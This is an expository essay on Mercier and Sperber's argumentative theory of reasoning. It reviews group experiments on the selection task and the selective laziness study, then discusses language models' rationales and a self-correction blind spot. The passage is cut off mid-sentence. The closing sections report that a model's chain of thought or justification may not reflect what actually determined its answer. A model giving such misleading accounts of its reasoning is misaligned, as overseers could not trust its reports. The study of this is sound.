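# The argumentative theory of reasoning and the reasons language models give

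## What the argumentative theory says

The argumentative theory of reasoning is a hypothesis by the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber that the human ability to reason evolved because it let people exchange reasons. Speakers could persuade listeners who would not simply take their word, and listeners could judge whether the reasons were good. Sperber sketched the idea in papers published in 2000 and 2001. Mercier and Sperber compared it with several decades of experiments on human thinking in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), and published a book, *The Enigma of Reason*, in 2017.

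They oppose a much older view, held in some form by most people, that reasoning helps individuals form sounder beliefs and make better decisions, partly by catching the mistakes of snap judgement. In a 2018 interview with ProSocial World, they called that view "intellectualist" and their own "interactionist".

### Bad alone, better in company

Suppose a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball costs five cents. In *The Argumentative Theory*, a 2016 review of the evidence, Mercier writes that people working on this problem alone look for support for ten cents and don't check that it is sound. In a group, a single member who has the right answer nearly always convinces the others.

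Many experiments have found that people reason better in response to others than on their own. On average, about 40% of people fail to draw the conclusion "not p" from "if p then q" and "not q". Yet people easily handle the same form of argument when they need it to assess what someone else has told them. People rarely think of objections to an opinion when they are defending it to an experimenter who never challenges them. But when mock jurors who had reached a verdict met a different one, almost all of them found arguments against it. Groups also do far better than individuals on the Wason selection task, a well-known card puzzle.

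*Précis of The Enigma of Reason* (Mercier and Sperber, 2019) draws two puzzles from this record. If reason is an all-purpose aid to thought, why did only humans evolve it, and why does it work so poorly in them?

Recent psychology usually explains the function of reasoning with dual-process theories. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarises them as dividing the mind into System 1, which is fast and effortless but makes systematic errors, and System 2, or reasoning, which is slow and conscious and evolved to correct those errors. Mercier and Sperber think the evidence points the other way. They argue that reasoning introduces mistakes of its own, and that people who reason about a conclusion they have already reached by intuition tend to rationalise it rather than correct it. They accept that reasoning sometimes corrects an intuition, but doubt that it does so often enough to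 explain why such a demanding ability evolved or why it has its peculiar features.

### Intuitions about reasons

Mercier and Sperber's alternative starts from inference, which they define as any process that takes in information and produces a conclusion that follows from it, certainly or probably. Animals infer constantly, and a pedestrian infers when she sees a car coming fast and stays on the kerb without thinking about why. In intuitive inference, a person may be conscious of the conclusion, and often feels confident in it, but is not conscious of the process that led to it and does not attend to reasons. Mercier and Sperber suppose that the mind contains many specialised mechanisms of this kind, such as those for recognising faces, judging distances and guessing what a speaker means.

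Inference is a mental process, while an argument is a representation, a set of premises laid out as support for a conclusion. The philosopher Gilbert Harman warned in 1986 against confusing the steps of an argument with the steps of an inference. Mercier and Sperber (2019) illustrate the difference in *Replies to Critics*. Someone tells you that Ira is in Paris or in London, and that he is not in London. You can deduce that he is in Paris. If you are already sure that he is not in Paris, the deduction is the same, but you infer, in the sense of coming to believe, that your informant is wrong.

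On this account, a reason is information that someone represents as supporting a conclusion. For example, the fact that line A wasn't working this morning becomes a reason when someone takes it to favour taking line B. Mercier and Sperber propose that humans have a mechanism specialised for this relation, which takes premises and a conclusion as input and produces an intuition about how well the premises support the conclusion. Their illustration is Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". Nearly everyone finds the step compelling as soon as they consider it, without needing a theory of why it is good, and philosophers still dispute what the right theory is.

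Reasoning is finding and evaluating reasons, and people do both by intuitive inference about reasons. They can consciously connect several steps, say them aloud, and decide to accept a conclusion because of them. But each step depends on a judgement that one claim follows from another, and that judgement is an intuition like any other. People have no second, higher system that corrects their intuitions. Reasoning looks like a general faculty only because reasons can concern any subject, so a mechanism with one narrow task can work on every topic.

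One consequence of the theory is that a stated reason may be poor evidence of how the speaker came to the view. When a critic asked what to make of the explanations that participants give in experiments, Mercier and Sperber replied that the reasons probably played no causal part in producing the answers, and that this is generally true of the reasons people produce. Their own 2011 article allows exceptions. It says that people do accept some conclusions by reflecting on reasons, and it discusses a class of decisions, described below, that people make because they can find reasons for them.

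### Speakers and wary listeners

Mercier and Sperber look to communication to explain why a species would evolve a mechanism with such an odd task. Communication lasts only if both sides gain from it, because listeners who lose by listening will stop, and speakers will then have no reason to speak. But speakers often gain by misleading. Some animal signals, such as a deer's antlers, are reliable because only an honest signaller has the resources to produce them. Human speech mostly has no such guarantee, since saying that a river is safe to cross takes the same effort whether or not it is true.

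Listeners therefore need what Sperber and colleagues named epistemic vigilance, a set of checks that guard against false or misleading communication. They mainly rely on two. They adjust their trust to the speaker's competence and goodwill, and children as young as three already take rough account of competence. Listeners also compare what they hear with what they already believe, and grow suspicious when the two conflict.

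Both checks lead a careful listener to reject some true messages along with false ones. In Mercier's 2016 example, Sarah plans to take subway line A. If her partner, Martin, only says "No, take line B", she may well ignore him. If he adds that line A was not running this morning, she will probably change her plan. He has given her a premise she is willing to accept, and shown her that accepting it fits better with giving up line A than with sticking to it. She can weigh this argument without relying on his authority. Sarah gains a belief that she would otherwise have rejected out of caution, and Martin gets his message across. Mercier and Sperber argue that this double benefit kept the exchange of reasons going and set off an arms race, in which speakers grew better at displaying support for their claims and listeners grew better at testing it.

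### Function and use

In the biological sense used here, a function of a trait is an effect that explains why the trait evolved and persisted. A trait can have several functions, and its design can show which is the main one. Human feet serve for both walking and running, but the flat-footed stance suits walking better, which is good evidence that walking is their main function. Many uses of a trait are not functions, such as playing the trumpet with the mouth.

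Mercier and Sperber claim that reasoning has a mainly argumentative function, but they accept that people also use it alone, for example to work out a proof. They allow that its benefits to solitary thinkers may have helped it to spread, but they dispute that solitary thought explains its design. They also distinguish the function of reasoning from a speaker's goal in using it. A party member may offer reasons to show loyalty, but a badge or a slogan would show loyalty too, so this use probably had little influence on how the capacity for reasoning evolved.

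Nobody can watch reasoning evolve, so an obvious objection is that stories about its function are easy to invent. Mercier answered this in a 2011 talk, *The Argumentative Theory*, by pointing out that if you suppose a hammer is for driving screws, you can try it and find out. A claim about function implies that a thing will do some jobs well and others badly, and those implications can be tested. This seems right, but it tests only the fit between design and function in people living now, and more than one evolutionary history could have produced a good fit.

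Peter Godfrey-Smith and Kritika Yegnashankaran raised a version of that worry in their commentary on the 2011 article. They suggested that reasoning might have the form of a dialogue and still have the function of helping individuals deliberate. Mercier and Sperber replied by asking whether a computer scientist who wanted a program to reason, but not to argue, would build it as a dialogue between two parties. The reasoning programs they knew of typically had no such structure, so they took the dialogue form of human reasoning as evidence that its function is to argue.

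### From arguing to justifying

In the 2011 version of the theory, reasoning had one main function, argument, which included both producing and evaluating arguments. The 2017 book gives reasoning two main functions, and so changes the theory's name from "argumentative" to "interactionist".

The addition is justification, which means giving reasons for what one already believes or has done. Humans cooperate with people outside their families more than any other primate does, and they choose partners largely by reputation. An action can be interpreted in several ways, so anyone who wants to keep a good reputation has a motive to offer the favourable interpretation, and everyone else has a motive to check it. In a passage quoted in Philosophy Now's *The Enigma of Reason by Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber*, the book describes giving reasons and reacting to them as a way to "establish reputations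 and coordinate expectations".

Martin argues to change Sarah's mind about the subway, but he justifies missing her birthday dinner so that she will still think of him as reliable. Whether she also comes to share a belief about trains is incidental to the justification. The reasons he gives may be word for word the same, and Mercier and Sperber see no clear line between the two uses. They do draw a line between justifying and explaining. A participant who says "I'm too tired to think" to account for a wrong answer has explained it but has not given a reason in its favour.

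The size of this change is debatable. The 2011 article already described people defending their decisions and actions, but treated this as preparation for later arguments. The later version treats the need to justify oneself as a selection pressure in its own right. It also ties reasons less closely to persuasion, because a justification can succeed when the listener merely finds the speaker's conduct understandable.

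### What should follow if the theory is right

The argumentative theory predicts that speakers will mostly find reasons for their own side, which psychologists call myside bias or confirmation bias. This bias is useful to someone trying to convince another person, since arguments for the other side would not help, though the older view is that it is simply a defect. The theory also predicts that the bias will appear only when people are producing reasons. Mercier and Sperber do not count it as bias when a man looks for his keys in his trousers, without considering his jacket, because he remembers putting them there. He is trusting his memory.

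In 1980, Asher Koriat and colleagues published an experiment that shows the bias in people who had nobody to persuade. Participants answered general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome, and rated their confidence. Some had to write reasons for their answer, and others reasons against it. Those who wrote supporting reasons were just as overconfident as a control group that wrote none, which suggests that the control group had already been thinking of supporting reasons unprompted. Participants who wrote opposing reasons were much less overconfident.

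The theory also implies that speakers will be undemanding about their own reasons, or "lazy", as Mercier and Sperber put it. Suppose Sarah and Martin are choosing a flat, and Martin favours Brooklyn because his commute would be shorter. Sarah could object that hers would be longer, or would fall at rush hour, or would take her through a bad part of town. Anticipating every possible objection would take Martin a lot of effort, most of it wasted. It is easier for him to offer the first passable reason and let her say what is wrong with it, but this fails when nobody is there to object.

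The theory predicts that listeners, unlike speakers, are hard to satisfy but willing to accept a good argument even when it goes against them. In 1979, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave students arguments for a new comprehensive exam. Some heard strong arguments that cited data on graduate schools' preferences, while others heard weak ones, such as that undergraduates should take the exam because graduate students have to. Students whom the exam would affect were much more influenced by the strong arguments than by the weak ones.

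The prediction that people evaluate others' arguments well is the one most exposed to contrary evidence. In 1979 Charles Lord and colleagues gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies of deterrence with nearly identical methods and opposite results, and each camp rated the study that contradicted its view as worse conducted. Mercier and Sperber reply that these people were not really evaluating the studies but producing counterarguments to protect an opinion they already held, with nobody there to answer them. That may be so, but the reply reclassifies an awkward result about evaluation as a result about production. In his review, Mercier admits that evaluation is harder to measure than production, and he lists whether prior belief biases evaluation itself as an open question. Mercier and Sperber have also said that proof of a deep bias against reasons that challenge people's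 views would count against their hypothesis.

If people are biased when they produce reasons but fair when they evaluate them, the value of reasoning should depend on how much of each they do. Mercier sorts cases by how much dialogue they involve and how much the views conflict.

| Situation | Little or no conflict | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning alone | Weak support piles up for the opinion already held | The option with the most available reasons wins |
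| Hearing an argument, with no chance to discuss it | The listener thinks of objections that nobody answers, and may harden | A strong enough argument changes the listener's mind |
| Discussion | Agreement deepens and may become more extreme | The best-defended view, usually the best available, gains ground |

The large gains occur only in the last cell, and only when the people talking share some interest in getting the answer right. People who agree on the main issue can still make these gains. Twelve Quakers who campaigned in Britain against the slave trade agreed about slavery, yet their meetings led them to a realistic programme. Mercier and Sperber suggest this may be because the Quakers still disagreed about how to achieve their aim.

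When people reason alone about conflicting options and their intuitions are weak, they pick the option they could most easily defend. Decision researchers call this reason-based choice. Christopher Hsee offered participants either a two-ounce chocolate shaped like a cockroach, worth two dollars, or a half-ounce chocolate shaped like a heart, worth fifty cents. Sixty-eight per cent chose the roach, though more than half thought they would enjoy the heart more. On this reading, they chose it because size and price are easier to defend as reasons than disgust. Mercier and Sperber say that if such a reading is right in a given case, the effect should be stronger when people are answerable for their choice, weaker when they have a distracting mental task, and absent in other animals.

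Mercier and Sperber concede that other theories yield most of these predictions one at a time, so the evidence for their theory is largely that it explains them together. The contrast between producing and evaluating arguments distinguishes it more clearly from its rivals. People are rather good at finding fault with claims they dislike, for example. If myside bias came from the limits of working memory, as some psychologists believe, they should find this as hard as finding fault with claims they favour.

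### Why listeners have to care about truth

The moral psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who admired the 2011 article, told a seminar that reasoning "was not designed to pursue the truth" but to help people win arguments. Many readers have understood the theory that way, and Mercier and Sperber are partly responsible, since their abstract says that skilled arguers seek support for their views rather than truth. In their response to commentators, they said this was the misunderstanding they most wanted to correct. They explained that they had written more about producing arguments than about judging them because the literature had more on producing them.

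According to the argumentative theory, arguments can persuade in the long run only if listeners judge them accurately enough to benefit from listening. If listeners could not tell good arguments from bad, they would be no safer with reasons than with bare assertions, and would do best to ignore both. Speakers would then gain nothing by arguing and would eventually stop. Speakers do not have to aim at truth themselves. They argue for whatever it suits them to have others believe, and truth constrains them because they have to convince listeners who can evaluate their arguments.

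"Well enough" is a modest standard, because listeners judge whether a conclusion follows from what they already accept, which may be false. Early twentieth-century geologists who argued against continental drift, for example, reasoned competently from what was then known.

### Language models and two questions

A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. Much of that text consists of reasons people wrote for other people, in court judgments, proofs, product reviews and excuses. Developers then usually train the model further by reward. The model writes responses, some procedure scores them, and training adjusts the network to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may reflect what human judges prefer or come from a program that checks the final answer against a known solution.

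Many current models write a chain of thought, or step-by-step text, before they give an answer. Each new word depends on the words already written, so this text can influence the answer, but it does not necessarily show what determined the answer. A rationale is any text offered as the reasons for an answer, whether written before or after it. The timing may matter. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) compared reasoning traces from eight models with the same models' justifications, across 3,182 pairs, and the traces scored higher on nearly every measure of argument quality.

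One question is whether language models inherit the justificatory function of reasoning along with the human text they learn from. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) comes close to saying that they do. It argues that an exchange with a model looks like the dialogue in which reasoning works, but has the structure of solitary reasoning, with ample reasons for one side. However, a model might reproduce the one-sidedness of human argument just as it reproduces human spelling, and that resemblance is not enough for a function in Mercier and Sperber's sense. A function requires something like selection. The place to look for it is training by reward, where the behaviors that persist depend on their effect on the person or system that scored them.

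The other question is whether justifying is a kind of inferring, and the theory provides part of the answer. A person who looks for a reason to support an opinion they already hold infers that the reason supports the opinion. The psychology of argument doesn't establish whether they also infer from that reason an opinion they already believed.

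## The selection task, alone and in groups

The selection task, which Peter Wason introduced in 1966, is the most widely used task in the psychology of reasoning. In a typical version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The participant has to say which cards to turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel also has an even number.

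| Card | What may be on the back | Could it break the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| A | An even or an odd number | Yes, if the number is odd |
| K | An even or an odd number | No, because the rule covers only vowels |
| 4 | A vowel or a consonant | No, because either letter may go with an even number |
| 7 | A vowel or a consonant | Yes, if the letter is a vowel |

The right answer is A and 7, but most people choose A and 4. Turning over the 4 feels like a test because a vowel on the back would fit the rule, but a consonant there wouldn't break it. To see why the 7 matters, people have to reason from "not even" to "not a vowel", a step many miss even in simpler tests. Only about one person in ten solves the task alone, and Mercier and Sperber report that paying people for right answers does not help.

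People who choose A and 4 may be looking for cases that confirm the rule, or they may just be picking the cards it mentions. If they are only matching, myside bias would start after they have chosen, when they look for reasons for their cards and don't reconsider the 7. The first mistake is not myside bias, since they have no view about the rule to defend.

### Groups that start out wrong

In 1998 the psychologists David Moshman and Molly Geil had people discuss the standard version of the task in small groups. Trouche, Sander and Mercier report in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* that 70% to 80% solved it, compared with 10% to 20% when the same people, or others from the same population, worked alone. In *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues report six studies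 using the selection task in which most people, including specialists, underestimated how much discussion helps.

Psychologists often describe such results with the phrase "truth wins", meaning that one member who has understood the problem can convince the rest. But a group doesn't need such a member at the start. Massolo and Traversi point out in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types* that some of Moshman and Geil's groups succeeded although none of their members had the answer at first.

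The largest body of evidence on this is *DeliData* (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2021), a collection of 500 online discussions of the task among groups of two to five people. Each person chose cards alone, discussed the problem in a chat room for several minutes, and then chose again. The share who chose exactly the right cards rose from 11% to 33%. In 43.8% of the groups where at least one person ended with the right answer, nobody had started with it.

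A group can do this because its members' wrong answers may be wrong in different ways. One member might choose A and 4, and another might want to turn over all four cards. The second answer is also wrong, but it includes the 7, so the group can discuss which cards could break the rule. Mercier and Sperber describe the general process as keeping the correct parts of several partly wrong answers. The chat records fit this description. Groups that found the answer when no member had it at the start used more of their messages for reasoning than groups that started with a solver (43.8% against 37.8%), and fewer for proposing solutions.

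Some of these people might have found the answer by looking at the problem again, since Karadzhov and colleagues had no control group that chose twice without talking. They also found that when exactly one member had chosen correctly before the discussion, that person convinced at least one other in only 35% of discussions. This is well below the near-certain success that Mercier describes. One reason may be that some of these members had guessed. There are sixteen ways to turn or leave four cards, so a person choosing at random would be right about 6% of the time and would have no argument to offer.

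The setting also matters. In a pilot with 53 volunteers from a university psychology department, the share of right answers rose from 19% to 57%, while among paid online workers it rose from 11% to 32%.

*The effect of diversity on group decision-making* (Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford, 2024), a later analysis of the 500 discussions, found that groups improved more when their members started with a larger number of different answers. Having a member who started with the right answer had no statistically significant effect on improvement (p = 0.079). Such a member may still be useful. A group with one starts with a higher score and so has less room to improve, and a result that narrowly misses significance is not evidence of no effect.

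### Arguments against confidence

Even when a group adopts a solver's answer, arguments may not be the cause. People who have worked out an answer tend to be more confident in it, so groups could be following their most confident member. An earlier experiment, in which pairs solved easy mathematical problems, gave this idea some support. The more confident partner was wrong in 12 pairs, and seven of those pairs adopted the wrong answer.

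Trouche and colleagues tested the two explanations in 2014 with other problems that give most people a strong but wrong intuition. They first gave 42 students in Paris three such problems, including the bat and ball. After answering each one, the students read a printed argument by an earlier participant. It contained no phrases such as "it's obvious" or "I guess" that might reveal how sure the writer was. Students with a wrong answer who read an argument for the right one switched in 18 of 40 cases. Students with the right answer read an argument for a wrong one in 35 cases, and none of them switched.

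The next experiment used a puzzle about three people. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people answer that it cannot be determined, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

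Of 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer, 65 changed their minds after reading a single argument, and 62 of those could then explain the right answer. People who had been confident in their answer were no less likely to switch. Those who had thought most highly of their own reasons switched more often than the others (46% against 30%). Trouche and colleagues suggest that the argument was simple enough to persuade some people before they began thinking of objections.

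They also checked that people weren't just responding to persuasive wording. They changed the question so that "cannot be determined" became correct, then showed people the same arguments. Only one person in 26 gave up the right answer.

Trouche and colleagues then had students at the University of Neuchâtel try the puzzle first alone and then in groups of three to five. The share of right answers rose from 22% to 63%. All 11 groups that contained a member with the right answer adopted it. In five of them, only one person had been right and everyone else had agreed on a wrong answer. In four, the most confident member had been wrong. Three other groups found the answer even though everyone had started with "cannot be determined".

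The perfect record depends partly on the exclusion of one group. That group contained a solver but rejected "yes" because some people, such as widowers, may be neither married nor unmarried. Trouche and colleagues left it out because its members had understood the logic. That seems fair, but the case also shows that a group can follow an argument and still dispute a premise.

The students then worked alone on two new puzzles, one of which really had no determinable answer. Success required solving both, and 39% of the students did. They had evidently learned something about the problem, which they could not have done by deferring to a confident speaker.

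Ten-year-olds showed the same pattern on two arithmetic problems, but not on a third, about a collector who buys and sells a stamp. Only eight of the 13 groups that included a child who had solved it ended up with the right answer, and the children's confidence predicted the outcome about as well as who was correct. The children who had solved it had given sound reasons for their answers, so lucky guessing can't explain the failures. Arguments can therefore outweigh confidence, but they don't always, even when a problem has a provable answer that children can understand.

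### Where discussion helps less

Research in Japan has also found large gains from discussing the selection task, so the effect isn't limited to Western students. It does vary with the subject matter. Massolo and Traversi had Argentine psychology students judge whether the conclusions of short arguments followed from their premises, first alone and then in groups of up to five. When the arguments concerned ordinary facts, accuracy rose from 71% to 78%. No group got an item right unless at least one member had been right alone. When only one member had been right, the group succeeded 27% of the time. Participants could answer only "follows" or "does not follow", so many of these lone members may have guessed.

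Massolo and Traversi repeated the study with arguments about abortion, and accuracy rose from 67% to 77%. This time, assuming that groups adopted what at least two-thirds of their members already thought accounted for 48% of the groups' right answers, compared with 21% for assuming that truth won. They suggest that members argued about abortion instead of logic, but call this idea highly speculative. Oddly, groups were worse than individuals at rejecting invalid arguments for conclusions that the participants opposed (65% right against 77%). If people find fault most easily with claims they dislike, groups should have done especially well on these.

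Since 92% of the participants supported abortion, most of the groups agreed on the issue before they started. Mercier and Sperber expect groups that already agree to harden their view, but mostly in artificial settings, such as juries, committees and experiments, where they have to debate anyway. The three Neuchâtel groups that began unanimous and wrong are a small exception. In a review of research on group reasoning, Moshman concludes that groups are sometimes more rational than any of their members and sometimes less, depending on their size, their circumstances and how they function.

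### From good performance to function

If reasoning evolved for argument, it should work best when people argue, so Mercier and Sperber count the success of groups as evidence for their theory. But that success supports their theory over others only if the others do not also predict it.

A simpler explanation for the groups' success is that right answers are easy to recognise. A larger group is more likely to include someone who finds the answer, and the rest need only accept it. Suppose that one person in ten can solve the selection task and that a solver always convinces the others. The chance that a group of five contains at least one solver is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If one person in five can solve it, the chance is 67%, which is not far below the success rate of Moshman and Geil's groups. The DeliData totals are an even closer match. In that dataset, 11% of participants solved the task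 alone. At that rate, about 30% of three-person groups would contain a solver, and 33% of participants were right after discussion.

But the totals don't show how the groups reached their answers. Karadzhov and colleagues found that many solvers convinced nobody, and many successful groups had no solver at all. It also isn't enough for people to see the right answer. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017) gave the bat-and-ball problem and a version of the marriage puzzle to 226 students in classes averaging 19 people. After a few minutes of solitary work, half the classes could discuss their answers with their neighbours, while the other half could only look at their neighbours' answers. The right answer spread when people could talk, but hardly or not at all when they could only look, even though anyone who saw a neighbour's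 "5 cents" for the bat-and-ball problem could have checked it with one addition.

Mike Oaksford and colleagues suggested in 1999 that group members might accept the right answer from whoever seems smartest, or might try harder in a group. Mercier and Sperber replied that transcripts show people holding out until someone has thoroughly convinced them they were wrong. General intelligence correlates only modestly with success on the selection task (0.33), so the smartest member would be an unreliable guide, and members tend to judge who is smart from the quality of the arguments. As for effort, decades of research have found that groups usually achieve less than their members' abilities would allow.

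These replies count against the idea that people recognise bare answers or clever speakers. They are weaker against the idea that people recognise good *arguments* through a general ability to see what follows from what. Following a proof is easier than finding one, whatever reasoning evolved for. But that ability doesn't explain why people fail to check their own answers, when someone who has chosen A and 4 could go through the four cards in under a minute. Mercier and Sperber predict this neglect because, on their view, speakers leave the checking to their listeners. A general reluctance to spend effort on an answer that already feels right would also produce it.

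Jonathan Evans, a psychologist who helped to develop dual-process theories, accepts much more of the argumentative theory. In *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing* (Evans, 2011), a commentary on the 2011 article, he grants that reasoning may have evolved primarily for argument. He holds that it was then "exapted" (put to a use it was not selected for) to support reflective thought and decisions that depend on weighing consequences, both of which he regards as uniquely human.

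Mercier and Sperber doubt that solitary thought explains the design of reasoning. This is an objection to Evans only if he means that evolution redesigned reasoning for its new role in solitary thought. If it had, we would expect people thinking alone to be better at testing their first ideas than they are. If Evans means only that people have found an important new use for an old ability, he and Mercier and Sperber can both be right, and they differ mainly over how much the new use matters.

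Evans and David Over had earlier proposed that conscious reasoning lets people deal with novelty and anticipate the future, which would make it chiefly an aid to planning. Mercier and Sperber object that this description fits learning just as well, and perhaps cognition in general. The objection is fair, but a defender of the planning view could say more specifically that reasoning evolved to compare imagined courses of action before anyone risks trying one. If so, people should be good at finding flaws in their own plans, since they will suffer if they miss them. The evidence on myside bias suggests that they are much better at finding flaws in other people's plans.

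Reasoning might also have evolved to help people act together. Massolo and Traversi cite Michael Tomasello's view that humans developed abilities for collective action because they had to cooperate to find food. Mercier and Sperber's theory already includes part of this idea. Their 2011 article describes argument as a way to overcome disagreements in groups that cooperate, and the later version of their theory gives justification a role in coordinating what people expect of each other.

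The two accounts differ over what a discussion has to achieve. Hunters who need to stay together may do better to agree quickly on a mediocre route than to hold out for the best one. If reasoning evolved mainly for coordination, one might expect lone dissenters to give way to majorities. The dissenters who were right won in Neuchâtel, but majorities explained more of the outcome in the abortion study. The abortion items had provable answers, so it may not be enough to say that groups follow the majority when nobody can settle the question by argument.

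The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes agrees with Mercier and Sperber that dialogue comes first, and argues that deduction grew out of argumentative practices. Massolo and Traversi connect her work with Cecilia Heyes's proposal that many human ways of thinking are "cognitive gadgets", which people build on a small genetic starter kit and pass on through culture. If reasoning is a gadget of this kind, it could suit argument very well even if natural selection produced no special mechanism for it.

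Mercier describes an experiment in which three-year-olds heard two characters say which way a dog had gone. One explained that he had seen it go that way, while the other just repeated his claim after the word "because". The children tended to believe the first. Anthropologists have also repeatedly seen people argue in small traditional societies, so reasoning doesn't depend on schooling or a tradition of formal logic. But children learn much of their language and culture by the age of three, so it is unclear how much of the ability they inherit.

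The rival account that is hardest to distinguish from the argumentative theory agrees with the older view that reasoning evolved to improve knowledge and decisions, but holds that it evolved to do this in groups. Myside bias would then divide the work. Each person builds the case for one view, others look for mistakes, and the group ends up with better beliefs than anyone could reach alone. This account explains all the successes described above as well as Mercier and Sperber's does.

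The two accounts should predict different behaviour when everybody agrees. A mechanism designed to improve the group's beliefs ought to prompt someone to argue the other side, whereas one designed for persuasion would either stay inactive or produce more support for the shared view. Polarisation in like-minded groups therefore favours Mercier and Sperber's account. But they themselves call such discussions artificial, which makes the polarisation weak evidence of what reasoning evolved to do in natural conditions.

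Group experiments also don't fully support Mercier and Sperber's central contrast between producing and evaluating reasons. In their ProSocial World interview, they attribute groups' success to members evaluating each other's reasons. But another member's argument is usually also new to the listener, and it often comes from someone who has understood the problem better. To test whether people judge an argument more strictly just because it is someone else's, an experimenter would have to show them their own arguments under another person's name.

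## Judging one's own argument as someone else's

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Trouche, Johansson and colleagues got people to judge their own arguments as if a stranger had written them. They adapted a method from research on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that an experimenter has swapped their choice for another. In one such study, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people whether they agreed with various moral statements, then secretly reversed some of their answers. Many participants missed the change and gave detailed arguments for the opposite of what they had first said.

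The problems this time were syllogisms with an unstated premise. In a problem of the same form, a shop sells apples, none of them organic, and the question is what follows about the shop's fruit. The correct answer is that some of it is not organic, because apples are fruit (the unstated premise), but it is tempting to say that none of it is. The 237 participants, all recruited online in the United States, answered five such problems. For each one, they chose from five answers and wrote an explanation.

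Participants then saw the five problems again. Each came with a reminder of their own answer and with an answer and argument from "another participant", and they could change their answer. For four of the problems, the reminder was accurate. For the other one, participants who had been wrong saw the right answer presented as their own, and those who had been right saw the most common wrong answer. The answer and argument from "another participant" on this problem were the ones they had given themselves a few minutes earlier.

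At the end, the experimenters described the trick and asked who had noticed it. About half said they had, and the main analysis excludes them. A second experiment added a step in which 174 new participants gave a quick, intuitive answer to each problem before writing any arguments.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had noticed the switch | 53% | 46% |
| Rejected their own argument (those who had not noticed) | 56% | 58% |
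| Rejected it when it supported a wrong answer | 66% (42 of 64) | 69% (34 of 49) |
| Rejected it when it supported the right answer | 41% (18 of 44) | 43% (16 of 37) |

More than half of the people who missed the switch therefore rejected an argument that had satisfied them when they wrote it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who picked between the two answers at random would reject the argument half the time. But people also rejected their bad arguments more often than their good ones, which is better evidence because random picking would not produce that difference.

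A questionnaire about bias could not have found this, because people who neglect to check their own arguments may not know that they do. If researchers instead had people rate arguments for and against their opinions, the arguments would differ in quality as well as in which side they supported. Trouche and colleagues point out that earlier evidence for the asymmetry the theory predicts came from comparing separate studies, in which people produced some arguments and evaluated others. In their experiment, the same person writes an argument and then judges the same words. The problems are syllogisms, which have provable answers, so the experimenters know which arguments should be rejected.

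### Other explanations

The second experiment partly tested whether people do better at judging simply because they are seeing the problem for a second time. Participants had already given an intuitive answer before they wrote their arguments, and this second look did not help. Of the 86 people who later missed the switch, 67 kept their intuitive answer to the crucial problem while they argued for it, and the group was about as likely to abandon a right answer (24%) as a wrong one (20%). Their accuracy fell from 53% to 43% when they wrote their arguments, then rose to 64% when they judged the same arguments as someone else's. The published percentages imply that only two of the 40 who had started wrong found the right answer by arguing.

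That deals with repetition, but the number of options had changed too. People had five answers to choose from when they wrote their arguments. When they judged them, nearly everyone chose between two, one of which was always right. Guessing alone would have raised accuracy from 43% to 50%. They did better than that, but some of the gain may have come from seeing the right answer singled out, not from finding a flaw in the argument. The classroom experiment with the bat and ball found that seeing a right answer is often not enough, but there the answer was a neighbour's, while here it was presented as the participant's own.

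The effect of excluding people who noticed the switch is harder to assess. People who had solved the problem noticed it more often than people who hadn't (64% against 41% in the first experiment, 61% against 30% in the second). *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a Discover article about the study, gives the sceptical reading that some of those who remained weren't paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers. Inattention alone wouldn't make them reject bad arguments more often than good ones. But the exclusion could have inflated the overall rate of rejection. Someone who finds an argument natural is probably more likely both to accept it and to recognise it as their own. If so, the exclusion disproportionately removed people who would have accepted their arguments.

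Participants might also have hidden that they had noticed the switch, for fear of losing their payment. In the second experiment, half of them first read that they would be paid whatever they said. This assurance made no significant difference to how many reported the switch (48% against 44%). A wish to please the experimenters is not a promising explanation either. Being invited to reconsider might make people more willing to change their answers, or more determined to look consistent, but it gives them no clue about which arguments are bad.

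The most important limitation is that the trick changed both the argument's apparent author and whether the participant's answer conflicted with the argument. Trouche and colleagues describe the asymmetry mainly in terms of conflict. On their account, people check an argument superficially when they agree with its conclusion, whoever wrote it, and more thoroughly when they disagree. Speakers normally agree with their own arguments and often disagree with other people's, so authorship and conflict go together in a real discussion.

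Mercier and Sperber likewise think that, for a given amount of effort, people will judge a reason the same way whoever offers it, though they may put more effort into understanding someone they respect. In an experiment they cite, people seemed to evaluate equally strong arguments the same way whether the source was highly trusted or highly distrusted. So the selective laziness study supports the claim that people are more critical as opponents than as authors, but it doesn't show that putting a different name on an argument would have the same effect without disagreement.

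### The same error in the user's turn and the model's

An experimenter can change the apparent author of a text given to a language model without changing the wording. The model receives a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or the model's. Researchers can write text into the model's turn and let the model continue from there, as though it had written that text itself.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) surveyed studies in which models failed to correct their own mistakes, or even to detect them, without outside help. Such failures could mean that the models didn't know the right answer. To test whether a model lacked the knowledge or failed to use it, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. In the simplest example, the user asks what 1 + 1 is, and "The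 answer is 3" appears in one place or the other. The model corrected the error in the user's message but ended its own reply without correcting the error there.

The tests included 286 trivial slips of this kind, 1,313 faulty solutions to school mathematics problems, and 448 solutions containing real mistakes by language models. Tsui defines the "self-correction blind spot" as

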